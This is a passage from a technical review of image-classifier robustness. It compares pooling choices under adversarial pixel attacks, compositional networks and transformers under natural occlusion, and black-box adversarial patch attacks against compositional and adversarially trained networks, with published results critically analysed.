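Defended models did worse here than an undefended one. On the automatically generated examples that changed how people read the image, with pixel changes limited to 0.4, an ordinary ResNet-18 agreed with people 51% of the time, while five defended models agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. The larger the changes used in adversarial training, the worse the resulting network did. This excessive invariance comes from training against pixel changes, not from pooling. When Tramèr and colleagues also trained for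 invariance to movement, by adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack, the networks agreed with people slightly more often, though still less often than the undefended one.

In photographs, pixel changes can be larger before this becomes a problem. Earlier work that Tramèr and colleagues cite found that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain, and that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. Those are three to four times the usual limits. Still, the result means a higher score against larger pixel changes isn't always an improvement.

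Max pooling over a 2×2 block passes on only the largest of four responses, so the other three can take any lower values without effect. Zhao and Li (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerability of Pooling in Convolutional Neural Networks by Strict Layer-Output Manipulation*, built an attack that exploits this by targeting the output of a pooling layer instead of the final class. One version searches for a noise-like image whose pooled responses match those of a real object, so that all the later layers produce the same output. Another makes small changes to an image that push its pooled responses towards those of a different class. Zhao and Li found pooling layers easier to exploit than convolutional or activation layers. But they report no success rates and no comparison with standard attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that networks with pooling are easier to fool overall.

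### Which response wins the maximum

A small change to the image can also switch which position supplies the maximum. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, counted these switches in an MNIST network under a 40-step PGD attack with a limit of 0.3. The position of the maximum changed in 40.9% of cases in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. They think the attack makes the network drop important features in this way. They don't say whether the network had ordinary or adversarial training.

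The switches alone don't establish that. Suppose a block holds the responses 8, 7, 0 and 0, and an attacker changes the first two to 7 and 8. The winner has moved, but the pooled value is still 8. In general, if the attacker changes the responses $r_i$ by amounts $e_i$,

$$\big|\max_i(r_i+e_i)-\max_i r_i\big|\;\le\;\max_i|e_i| ,$$

so a pooled value never changes by more than the largest change beneath it, however many winners switch. Ignoring which neighbour won is what pooling is for. The damage has to come from changes in the values, and the count of switches doesn't measure those.

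Zheng and colleagues also estimated how much each layer contributes to the errors. They trained a generator to turn a layer's responses back into pictures of digits, then measured the classifier's accuracy on these pictures. For an ordinary network under attack, accuracy was 52.6% after the first convolutional layer, which does not pool, and about 26% after the second, which does. It fell another 5 points at the third layer, which does not pool, and 12 at the fourth, which does. Accuracy fell more at each pooled layer than at the unpooled third, but the largest drop came at the first layer, before any pooling. In an adversarially trained network, no layer lowered accuracy by more than 5 points.

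They then replaced max pooling with average pooling and trained the networks adversarially. Accuracy improved in every comparison (the CIFAR-10 limit is 8/255):

| Accuracy under attack (%) | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 steps | 89.3 | 91.6 |
| MNIST, 100 steps | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, 100 steps | 45.7 | 47.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, 100 steps | 51.7 | 52.6 |

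The gain on CIFAR-10 is about one point, whereas adversarial training raised the accuracy of Kamath and colleagues' VGG16 by about 45 points at the same pixel limit. The MNIST gain is larger and grows with the number of attack steps, so the 40-step results understated the weakness of max pooling.

### Why averaging shrinks the input gradient

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give a reason why average pooling might help. Their argument starts from how designers set a network's weights before training. If a unit has $d$ inputs, its weights typically have size $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers. An attacker who may change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ moves each one in the direction that raises the output, so the effects add up:

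$$d\cdot\varepsilon\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt d .$$

The harm therefore grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many values as one 32 pixels wide, so by this estimate the same $\varepsilon$ changes the output seven times as much. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same growth for untrained deep networks of most common designs, with or without stride.

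Average pooling breaks the pattern because its weights are smaller. When it averages $a$ responses, each gets the weight $1/a$, where a convolution would have given about $1/\sqrt a$. For a 2×2 block that is 1/4 instead of 1/2. With $n$ such layers, averaging over $a_1,\dots,a_n$ responses without overlap, the gradient of an untrained network's class score $f$ shrinks as

$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{a_1a_2\cdots a_n}} .$$

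Three 2×2 layers should cut it to an eighth.

To test this after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used CIFAR-10 networks with six convolutional layers and a downsampling step after every second one. They trained 20 networks each with average pooling, max pooling and stride, enough that a lucky run is unlikely to explain the result. All had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, and the networks with average pooling were the most robust. Their advantage was smaller than predicted because training had made their gradients about ten times as large as they were at the start, which didn't happen in the networks with stride. Ruderman and colleagues saw something similar with image warps. Pooling made untrained networks more stable, but training removed most of the difference.

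Simon-Gabriel and colleagues leave the cause open. One plausible explanation is that averaging also shrinks the differences between class scores, which training then has to restore. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes no prediction, so a smaller gradient protects a network only if the gap between the right class and the others doesn't shrink with it. The gap does shrink in the dot example, where global average pooling divides both the effect of each pixel and the score of the white dot by 784, and the network ends up easier to fool. This is how analyses can disagree about whether averaging protects a network.

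Gradient-based training acts on the loss, which avoids part of this problem. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 up to 256 pixels by copying pixels, which adds no information. In ordinary networks, gradients and vulnerability grew with $\sqrt d$ even after training. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth with almost no loss of accuracy at first, but accuracy had begun to fall by the time the growth had nearly disappeared. In a separate comparison, penalising the gradient gave about the same balance of accuracy and robustness as training on attacked images. Both experiments used small pixel changes, at most 0.5% of the brightness range, where the linear approximation behind the penalty works best.

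All of this concerns attackers who change many pixels slightly. Averaging protects much less against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount, as with a patch.

### Max pooling against strided convolution

A later experiment seems to favour max pooling. In *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022) examined what newer networks lose by dropping it. They mainly proved that ordinary layers can imitate a maximum over many values only roughly or with a lot of computation. In a short robustness test, they also took a small ResNet with four max pooling layers, replaced these with convolutions, and attacked each version on CIFAR-10. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed amount, in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss.

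| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Weights (millions) | No attack | Step of 0.1 | Step of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 4.7 | 94.5 | 62.0 | 48.0 |
| Convolution, same window | 10.2 | 93.4 | 62.7 | 48.4 |
| Strided convolution | 4.9 | 89.2 | 54.9 | 38.9 |
| Convolution, 1×1 window | 5.3 | 87.5 | 49.6 | 33.8 |

Matoba and colleagues suggest that max pooling is harder to disturb because its output can change only through the largest response. But the network with strided convolution was 5.3 points behind the one with max pooling before the attack and 7.1 points behind at a step of 0.1, so most of that gap is not due to robustness. The larger convolutional network is nearly as accurate as the one with max pooling and just as robust. With an older architecture, LeNet, strided convolution was 2.4 points behind max pooling before the attack, about level with it at a step of 0.1 (46.0% against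 45.6%) and behind again at larger steps.

The attack is also weak because it takes only a single step. None of these networks had adversarial training, and PGD would probably have brought their accuracy close to zero, as it did for Kamath and colleagues' ordinary VGG16. The result of a single-step attack depends on how well the gradient at the original image predicts the loss further away, which can differ between networks even when equally small changes are enough to fool them.

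The results conflict less than they seem to. Average pooling did better than max pooling in both studies that compared them, and Matoba and colleagues didn't test average pooling. They disagree with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues only about max pooling and stride, where the earlier experiment is better because its networks were almost equally accurate before the attack. Together, the results suggest that average pooling resists pixel changes slightly better than max pooling, but it is unproven that max pooling resists them better than stride.

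### Pooling the tokens of a transformer

Transformers also pool, usually once, when they combine the tokens for all the image patches into a single list of numbers for classification. Many use a special class token, which gathers information from the other tokens, and discard the rest. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) compared this with taking the average, sum or maximum over all tokens.

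Ennadir and colleagues derive an upper bound on how often a small change to the input can move the pooled result by more than a set amount. For a simplified transformer with one layer, $n$ tokens and $d$ numbers per token, the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for the average, 1 for a single token, $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$ for the maximum and $\sqrt n$ for the sum. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 patches has 196 tokens, so the bound for the average is a fourteenth of the bound for a single token, and the bound for the sum is 14 times the bound for a single token. When they added random noise to the inputs, the sum moved a lot and the average stayed stable.

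The ranking by accuracy was different. These are their results for a small vision transformer:

| Accuracy (%) | Class token | Average | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) | 87.8 | 86.9 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| CUB-200-2011 (bird species) | 77.5 | 71.5 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| MiniPlaces (scenes) | 54.5 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 51.3 |

The average did best on scenes, where the whole picture matters. The class token did best on birds, where the species may depend on a small detail, so a defender who chose the average for its stability would lose six points on birds.

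It is doubtful that this would improve robustness. The sum is $n$ times the average, so a classifier that divides its weights by $n$ makes the same predictions from the sum as from the average, and the same attacks fool it. Yet the bounds for the two differ by a factor of 196, because they describe the scale of the pooled numbers. An attacker cares only about how far those numbers are from the boundary between two classes. Random noise is also a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker picks changes whose effects add up.

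## Compositional networks and partly hidden objects

Average pooling gives equal weight to positions that show the object and positions where a lamp post hides it. At every position, a compositional network (CompNet) scores both the object and an occluder as explanations and keeps the better one, so a hidden region lowers the object's overall score only slightly.

The method began as a backup for ordinary networks. *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used a standard network to classify each image and turned to a part model only when the network's confidence was low. The part model coped better with occlusion than the standard network but was less accurate on fully visible vehicles (92.1% against 99.2%). *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, He and colleagues, 2020)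 then merged the two into a single network. A longer article with the same title (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested it on more architectures and on object detection.

### Part types, templates and an occluder switch

A CompNet keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, called the backbone, and replaces the layers that predict a class from the feature maps. At each position $i$, the responses of all the detectors form a list of numbers $f_i$, which the CompNet scales to length 1. Before training the new layers, the researchers cluster these lists across all the training images. Each cluster centre $\mu_k$ represents a type of part, because image patches whose lists are closest to the same centre tend to look alike. One centre might represent the top of a bicycle wheel and another the side of a school bus.

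The von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions, says how likely a list is under part type $k$:

$$p(f_i\mid k)=\frac{e^{\sigma\,\mu_k\cdot f_i}}{Z(\sigma)}.$$

The product $\mu_k\cdot f_i$ measures how closely the two directions agree and equals 1 when they match exactly. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as they diverge, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\sigma=30$, the value used in the experiments, a list with a similarity of 0.9 to a centre is $e^3\approx 20$ times as likely as one with a similarity of 0.8.

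Each class $y$ has four templates. Template $m$ holds a weight $\alpha^m_{i,k,y}$ for every position and part type, which says how much to expect that part there. The weights at each position add up to 1, and the likelihood of the features under the template is

$$p(f_i\mid y,m)=\sum_k \alpha^m_{i,k,y}\;p(f_i\mid k).$$

A class needs several templates because, for example, a car's wheels appear in different places from the side and from the front. After training, each template mostly covers a certain range of viewpoints, even though the training labels give only the class.

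The occluder model uses the same part types but has no layout, since an occluder can appear anywhere. It consists of five sets of weights, learned from photographs that contain none of the objects of interest. Some of the five fit plain surfaces best and others fit textured ones.

Let $E^m_{i,y}$ be the logarithm of the object likelihood at position $i$ and $O_i$ the logarithm of the best occluder likelihood, each adjusted by a fixed prior probability of occlusion. The score of class $y$ is

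$$s_y=\max_m\;\sum_i\max\big(E^m_{i,y},\;O_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the occluder switch. The invented example below shows a car across four positions, with something in front of the last one. The occluder score is −5 at every position, and higher scores are better.

| Template | Object scores | Total without the switch | Total with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −2, −2, −2, −12 | −18 | −11 |
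| Bus | −4, −4, −4, −4 | −16 | −16 |

Without the switch, one bad position outweighs three good ones, and the bus scores higher than the car. With the switch, the last position lowers the car's score by only 5 points instead of 12, so the car scores higher. The reduction would still be 5 points if the object score there were −1,200.

### How the switch differs from pooling

Max pooling also takes a maximum, but it compares the responses of one detector at different positions. The switch compares two explanations of the same position, and the CompNet then adds up the results over all positions, so one missing part does little harm, but an object needs more than one matching part to win. In the example, average pooling of the object scores gives −4.5 for the car and −4 for the bus, so the bus wins. Max pooling gives −2 and −4, so the car wins. But max pooling would also choose the car if only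 one position looked like a car, with scores of −2, −12, −12 and −12. With the switch, the car's total would then be −17 and the bus would win.

The drawback is that a CompNet's new layers provide little tolerance to movement, which is the purpose of pooling. Unlike a deformable part model, a CompNet doesn't search for the best place to put each part. Some tolerance comes from pooling in the backbone, and some from templates that spread a part's weight over several positions. Beyond that, the object has to line up with the template. For classification, the researchers cropped the images around the object and placed the template at the centre.

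This makes a large difference in detection, where the program must also find the object. Standard detectors first propose boxes that may contain an object, and these boxes often cover only its visible part. On real photographs of unobstructed vehicles, a CompNet that relied on such boxes had an average precision of 60.0%. A version that slid its templates over the whole image and used the parts it found to estimate the corners of the box reached 89.4%.

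Aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky, so a template for them also learns the sky around them. This helps as long as the object is visible, but when most of it is hidden, the sky can outweigh what remains. Kortylewski and colleagues therefore separated each template into object and context. Reducing the weight of the context from 0.5 to 0.2 raised average precision from 40.4% to 59.6% on vehicles that were 60–80% hidden.

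### Vehicles behind artificial and real occluders

The main classification test uses vehicles from PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs labelled by viewpoint. The researchers covered part of each vehicle with white boxes, noise, textures or cut-out objects such as animals and plants. All networks trained only on unobstructed vehicles. The backbones were VGG-16, ResNet50 and ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet that runs several transformations in parallel. These are the results with cut-out objects:

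| Accuracy by share of the vehicle hidden (%) | None | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 62.2 |
| CompNet on VGG-16 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 88.1 | 72.8 |
| ResNet50 | 99.1 | 91.0 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| CompNet on ResNet50 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 88.7 | 72.9 |
| ResNeXt | 99.7 | 94.5 | 76.7 | 55.9 |
| CompNet on ResNeXt | 99.7 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 83.3 |

The ordinary ResNet50 and ResNeXt end in global average pooling and a single dense layer, so setting their rows beside the CompNet's gives a fairly direct comparison of pooling with templates and a switch. The CompNet matches them when nothing is hidden and is 15 to 27 points ahead at the highest level of occlusion.

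Artificial occluders may differ from real ones, so Kortylewski and colleagues also collected images of partly hidden vehicles from MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The networks in the next table were trained on unobstructed vehicles from MS-COCO. The last column shows results with CutPaste augmentation, which pastes all four kinds of artificial occluder onto the training images and makes the training set five times as large.

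| Accuracy on real occlusion (%) | None | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80%, with CutPaste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 | 80.8 |
| CompNet on VGG-16 | 99.1 | 92.5 | 87.3 | 82.2 | 90.4 |
| ResNet50 | 99.6 | 92.7 | 86.9 | 67.1 | 84.9 |
| CompNet on ResNet50 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| ResNeXt | 99.5 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 73.9 | 89.0 |
| CompNet on ResNeXt | 99.0 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 |

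Without augmentation, the CompNet's advantage is large with every backbone, but CutPaste removes most of it for the better backbones. The hardest level has only 73 test images, so 89.0% for the augmented ResNeXt and 91.8% for the CompNet mean 65 and 67 correct answers. A difference of two images is no evidence that the CompNet is better. The experiment does show that a CompNet reaches this accuracy without seeing any occluded object in training.

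VGG-16's accuracy at the hardest occlusion level depended on the kind of augmentation. It rose from 63.0% to 75.3% with CutOut, an older method that blanks out a random square of each training image, and to 80.8% with CutPaste. Both methods use random occluders, and neither study tried adversarial training with the most damaging occluder for each image.

The advantage also shrinks with more varied objects. In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, with 60–80% of each object hidden, a CompNet reached 16.0% accuracy and a ResNeXt trained with CutOut reached 10.5%. On unobstructed objects, the CompNet scored 94.2% and the ResNeXt 97.1%. Kortylewski and colleagues expect better models of objects that bend, such as animals, to help.

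### Discarding the occluder or being insensitive to it

A CompNet trained only on class labels can also map occluders, by comparing the two likelihoods at each position. The researchers checked these maps against the occluders' true outlines, using only images that the network had classified correctly. At a threshold that wrongly marked 20% of the visible area as occluded, the CompNet found 6 to 19 percentage points more of the occluded area than the 2019 part model, depending on the type of occluder. Cut-out objects were the hardest to locate, probably because of their irregular outlines.

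CompNets on VGG-16 located occluders more accurately than those on ResNet50 and ResNeXt, but the one on ResNeXt was the best classifier. Kortylewski and colleagues explain this by two routes to robustness. A classifier can detect the hidden positions and discard them, or its features can be insensitive to occlusion, as they are to changes in lighting. The two conflict to some extent, because a classifier can only detect an occluder that changes its features. They conjecture that CompNets on VGG-16 rely more on discarding hidden positions, and those on ResNet50 and ResNeXt more on insensitive features learned from ImageNet.

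On real occlusion at the hardest level, accuracy rises from 63.0% for the ordinary VGG-16 to 91.8% for the CompNet on ResNeXt, a gain of 28.8 points. About 10 of these points come from the better features of the ResNeXt backbone and 18 or 19 from the compositional layers, whichever change is made first. When the occluders were pasted cut-out objects, the ordinary ResNeXt was 6 points worse than the ordinary VGG-16, but with compositional layers it was 10 points better. Features learned from ImageNet may be robust to the kinds of occlusion found in photographs but not to pasted objects.

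This division is only approximate, because ResNeXt is a better network in other ways too, and the compositional layers include the templates as well as the switch. In their ablation of the ResNeXt model, the researchers left the switch on throughout and removed two training-loss terms that keep the part types and templates close to the features of real objects. Mean accuracy over all the artificial occluders then fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, barely above the 83.4% of the ordinary ResNeXt. The switch is evidently of little use unless the templates still describe what the objects look like. A template that has learned only to tell classes apart may give scores that can't be compared with those of the occluder model.

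### A benchmark with 23 classes

CompNets did much worse when another team tested them on different objects. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 88,000 images from videos in which objects hide one another. They fine-tuned every model only on unobstructed images. Their transformers included Swin, which starts from patches 4 pixels wide and merges them stage by stage.

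| Accuracy on real occlusion (%) | None | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompNet | 66.7 | 50.8 | 32.1 |
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 60.9 | 43.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1 | 66.5 | 49.6 |
| Swin with Mixup | 89.4 | 76.0 | 59.7 |

The CompNet came last at every level, behind networks that it had beaten on vehicles. Its accuracy also dropped more than theirs, by 35 points from the first column to the last, compared with 30 to 33 for the others.

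Kassaw and colleagues suspect that their images are too varied for the CompNet. Most of their 23 classes are animals, and they left out cars and boats because too few examples were unobstructed. Four rigid templates may suit a bus much better than a monkey. Misalignment could be another cause, since cropping around the visible part of an object puts the templates out of place. On unobstructed images, the CompNet was already 9 points behind VGG-16, although the two had been level on such images in the vehicle tests, so much of its deficit is not caused by occlusion.

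Augmentation made little difference to the strongest models. Mixup blends two training images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into another. When more than half of the object was hidden, Swin's accuracy was 59.4% without either method, 59.7% with Mixup and 58.1% with CutMix. Neither method imitates an occluder as closely as CutPaste does.

Kassaw and colleagues also asked twenty people to classify a sample of clearer images. With more than half of the object hidden, people got 80.0% right (excluding the two least accurate), Swin with Mixup 77.2% and the CompNet 44.0%. So for ordinary solid occluders, a good transformer was close to human accuracy.

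### Fences, snow and rain

Occluders with gaps are harder for these models than solid ones. Kassaw and colleagues drew grids and thin lines over the objects and compared Swin with people. At the highest level of occlusion, Swin was about 9 points behind people with grids and lines but about level with them with solid boxes. Each experiment had only five participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A likely reason for the gap is that a large box hides some patches entirely and leaves others fully visible, while a fine grid covers part of every patch.

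Scattered occlusion reduces the accuracy of convolutional networks even more. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify a picture from the names of the classes. They used pictures of 18 types of military vehicle and placed grey shapes over them, covering from 0 to 100% of the image in steps. Their robustness score is the average accuracy over these steps, divided by the accuracy with no occlusion.

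| Robustness score (%) | Snow | Rain | Block sliding across |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50x4 | 38.2 | 32.6 | 72.2 |
| Transformer, patches of 32 pixels | 50.2 | 45.9 | 75.0 |
| Transformer, patches of 16 pixels | 60.0 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The ResNet and the transformer with 16-pixel patches had the same accuracy on clear images (34.8%), so a difference in clear-image accuracy can't explain the 22-point gap between them in snow and rain. They were nearly level under the sliding block. Smaller patches did better, which is consistent with the explanation that fine occluders spoil whole patches. Larger models with better pretraining did better still. The best, with 1.88 billion parameters, was 88.5% accurate on clear images and 71.4% accurate in snow.

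Van Woerden and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can harm robustness. Training only a final layer on the vehicles raised one model's accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0% but lowered its snow score from 54.0% to 36.0%. The score is relative to accuracy on clear images, so this drop does not mean the model became less accurate in snow on average. Multiplying the two figures gives the average accuracy across all levels of snow, which was 30.0% before the training and 31.7% after it.

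The colour of an occluder also affects recognition, and the effect varies by architecture. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew stripes over 80 photographs, in black or in colours taken from the object or the scene. People recognised 87.4% of the objects behind black stripes and 85.5% behind stripes in the colours of the scene. Two of the three transformers also did worst with scene colours, though the effect was small. Older convolutional networks and Swin did worst with black.

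King and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on small ImageNet pictures with and without CutOut, then tested it on pictures with patches in the image's own colours. Accuracy was 61.6% without CutOut, 62.3% with the usual black squares and 65.7% with coloured ones. Training on occluders seems to protect mainly against similar-looking occluders, which limits how far the CutPaste results carry over to unanticipated ones.

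### Greying out the occluder

An occluder harms classification both by hiding the object and by adding a pattern of its own. *OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) compared types of occluder on a collection of 196 car models. Foliage and rubble lowered accuracy far more than plain grey shapes covering the same area, and drew the classifier's attention away from the car.

Their method is close in spirit to the occluder switch but works on pixels. It starts from DINOv2, a large transformer that learned without labels, partly by predicting the content of masked patches. At test time the method has four steps:

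1. Compare each patch of the image with patches from unobstructed cars, and mark those without a good match as anomalies.
2. Paint the anomalous regions grey.
3. Estimate from the anomaly scores how much of the image is hidden.
4. Choose the classifier that trained on about that much grey occlusion, from a set of eleven.

Gijzen and colleagues summarise accuracy across all levels of occlusion by the area under the curve. On this measure, OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than the same transformer fine-tuned on unobstructed cars, and 18.5 points higher than one fine-tuned on cars behind vegetation. Greying out and choosing the classifier each contributed to the gain.

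The first step becomes unreliable when little of the car is visible. On a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation of hidden from visible pixels, the score for rubble fell from 94 with 20% of the image covered to 58 with 80% covered. Any method that removes the parts it can't match has this problem, including a CompNet.

### Filling in what is missing

In *PRISM*, Wang, Han and Zhang (2026) take the opposite approach and try to restore the hidden features. Their network groups an image's features into a few "slots", which tend to correspond to objects or parts. It replaces each slot with the closest match from a memory of typical patterns learned from complete images, then writes the result back to the positions the features came from. Each stage of the network repeats this up to five times, with more rounds for harder images.

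The test blanks out random patches of ImageNet photographs. No model had seen such images in training.

| Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Nothing masked | 60% of patches masked | 80% of patches masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2-B1 | 78.7 | 53.8 | 39.6 |
| BiFormer-T | 81.4 | 60.4 | 42.1 |
| PRISM | 80.3 | 69.1 | 44.6 |

PRISM beats BiFormer-T, the best of the four other models tested, by 8.7 points with 60% of the image masked but by only 2.5 with 80% masked. Switching off PRISM's memory at test time reduced accuracy with 80% masked from 44.6% to 37.8% but hardly changed accuracy on full images. The drop may overstate what the memory adds, because the other layers had learned to work with it. Allowing only one round reduced accuracy to 31.4%, so the repetition matters at least as much as the memory.

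Blank patches are an easier case than the foliage and rubble in OASIC's tests because they add no distracting pattern. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM still needs testing on real occlusion. All the models in the table are small, with 11 to 13 million parameters.

### Do part models still have an advantage?

Kassaw and colleagues made the only direct comparison between a CompNet and transformers with ordinary supervised pretraining, and the CompNet scored 28 points lower when more than half of the object was hidden. Nobody appears to have tested a CompNet on the same occluded images as a large transformer trained with masking, such as DINOv2 or a masked autoencoder (which learns by reconstructing images from a small share of their patches). Gijzen and colleagues criticised the convolutional backbones of CompNets but did not test a CompNet, and the models compared with PRISM did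 not include a transformer trained with masking.

The CompNets of 2020 probably wouldn't win such a test, because their backbones are old and their best results are on a few kinds of vehicle. It is less clear whether a modern transformer would benefit from an occluder switch. OASIC's gains suggest that removing occluders can help even DINOv2, and CompNets also gained most from their strongest backbone when the occluders were artificial. But the CutPaste results suggest that suitable augmentation might achieve much the same thing more simply. A fair test would add a CompNet's templates and switch to DINOv2's features and compare the result with the same transformer fine-tuned on pasted occluders, using both animals and vehicles.

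## Adversarial patches against compositional networks and adversarially trained ones

A network that can recognize objects partly hidden by lamp posts and foliage might also resist adversarial patches, which also cover part of the image. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, tested this by attacking a CompNet trained without patches, an ordinary VGG16, and a VGG16 adversarially trained against them. On photographs of vehicles, the stronger of two single-patch attacks fooled the adversarially trained network on three quarters of the images it had classified correctly, and the CompNet on fewer than a fifth.

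### Two attacks that see only the scores

Both attacks are black-box. They try many patches on an image and use the model's output scores to decide what to try next.

In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) built Texture PatchAttack around a dictionary of textures. For each class, they used a VGG network to measure the textures of training photographs, clustered those textures, and generated 30 texture images. An image for a leopard class, for example, looks like a leopard's coat but contains no leopard. For each image under attack, a small network learns by trial and error which texture to use, which piece to cut from it and where to paste that piece.

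On ImageNet, patches covering an average of 3% of the image lowered a ResNet50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave no protection. One network trained this way had 45.5% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD but 1.3% under Texture PatchAttack. Plain coloured rectangles reduced its accuracy to zero while covering 0.5% of the image, compared with 4% to 6% for ordinary networks. The training may have made the network easier to fool with patches, though its architecture also differed from the others.

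The Sparse-RS attack (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) doesn't use a dictionary. It starts with a patch of randomly coloured squares and tries a random change to the patch's content or position. It keeps the change if it reduces the true class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class, then tries another. On an ImageNet VGG network, with patches of 20×20 pixels (0.8% of the image), Sparse-RS succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 46.1% for Texture PatchAttack and 98.3% for a white-box attack.

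Three of the four people who ran the CompNet test had also worked on Texture PatchAttack, so it helps that they also used another group's attack.

### Adversarial training with patches

The baseline comes from Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and let $\delta$ be the patch's content. The attacked image is

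$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{m,\,\delta}L(\theta,x',y)+L(\theta,x,y)\Big].$$

The second term keeps the network accurate on untouched images, which make up half of each training batch. The attack approximates the inner maximum with 25 PGD steps on the patch's pixels. In the most thorough version, it also tests moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right after each step, and makes the move that raises the loss most.

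Rao and colleagues used 8×8-pixel patches on images 32 pixels wide, covering about 6% of the area. Adversarial training with these patches cut the error rate under attack from 98.8% to 10.4% on German traffic signs and from 100% to 45.1% on CIFAR-10. Neither network lost accuracy on images without patches, unlike most networks adversarially trained against small pixel changes.

Training on randomly placed patches with random content left error rates of 79.9% and 99.9%. Augmentation with pasted occluders closes much of the gap to CompNets on natural occlusion, but it may likewise do little against occluders chosen by an attacker.

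Measured robustness also depends heavily on the attacker's effort. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on randomly placed patches had an error rate of 18.1% when the attack took 100 steps and 57.2% when it took 1,000.

### Results on vehicles

Cosgrove and colleagues used the vehicle images from PASCAL3D+ and let the attacker cover 10% of the image unless stated otherwise. Before any attack, the plain VGG16 was 98.8% accurate, the adversarially trained one 96.0%, and the CompNet, which uses VGG16 as its backbone, 98.2%. The table shows how often the attacks turned a correct answer into an error.

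| Attack success rate (%) | VGG16 | VGG16 with adversarial training | CompNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS, one patch | 99.6 | 75.4 | 18.0 |
| Texture PatchAttack, one patch | 91.6 | 34.2 | 7.8 |
| The same area split into four patches | 95.4 | 79.5 | 24.9 |
| The same area split into eight patches | 94.1 | 95.7 | 49.2 |
| One patch on 1% of the image | 33.6 | 13.1 | 2.7 |
| One patch on 50% of the image | 100.0 | 96.1 | 71.8 |

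The CompNet does best in every row, but it is less safe than its single-patch result suggests. Splitting the same area into eight patches raises the attacker's success rate from 7.8% to 49.2%. One likely reason is that each position in the CompNet's feature map depends on a square of the image up to 100 pixels wide, so several small patches can disturb more positions than one large patch, as a fence or falling snow does. The adversarially trained network was trained on single patches, and it did no better than the plain network against eight.

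The CompNet was right only about 28% of the time when the adversarial patch covered half of the image. A CompNet on the same backbone was right 88% of the time when pasted objects hid 40–60% of the vehicle. Covering half of the image may hide more or less than half of the vehicle, but the gap in accuracy suggests that the attacker's choices do much more harm than the loss of visible area.

The comparison with adversarial training isn't quite fair. Cosgrove and colleagues trained the baseline on Rao and colleagues' attack because training on Texture PatchAttack would have taken too much computation. They describe Rao and colleagues' attack as weaker than the two they later tested the baseline against. Rao and colleagues also kept their patches away from the centre of the image to avoid covering the object. Cosgrove and colleagues don't say whether they lifted this restriction, but if they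 didn't, the baseline was poorly prepared for patches in the middle.

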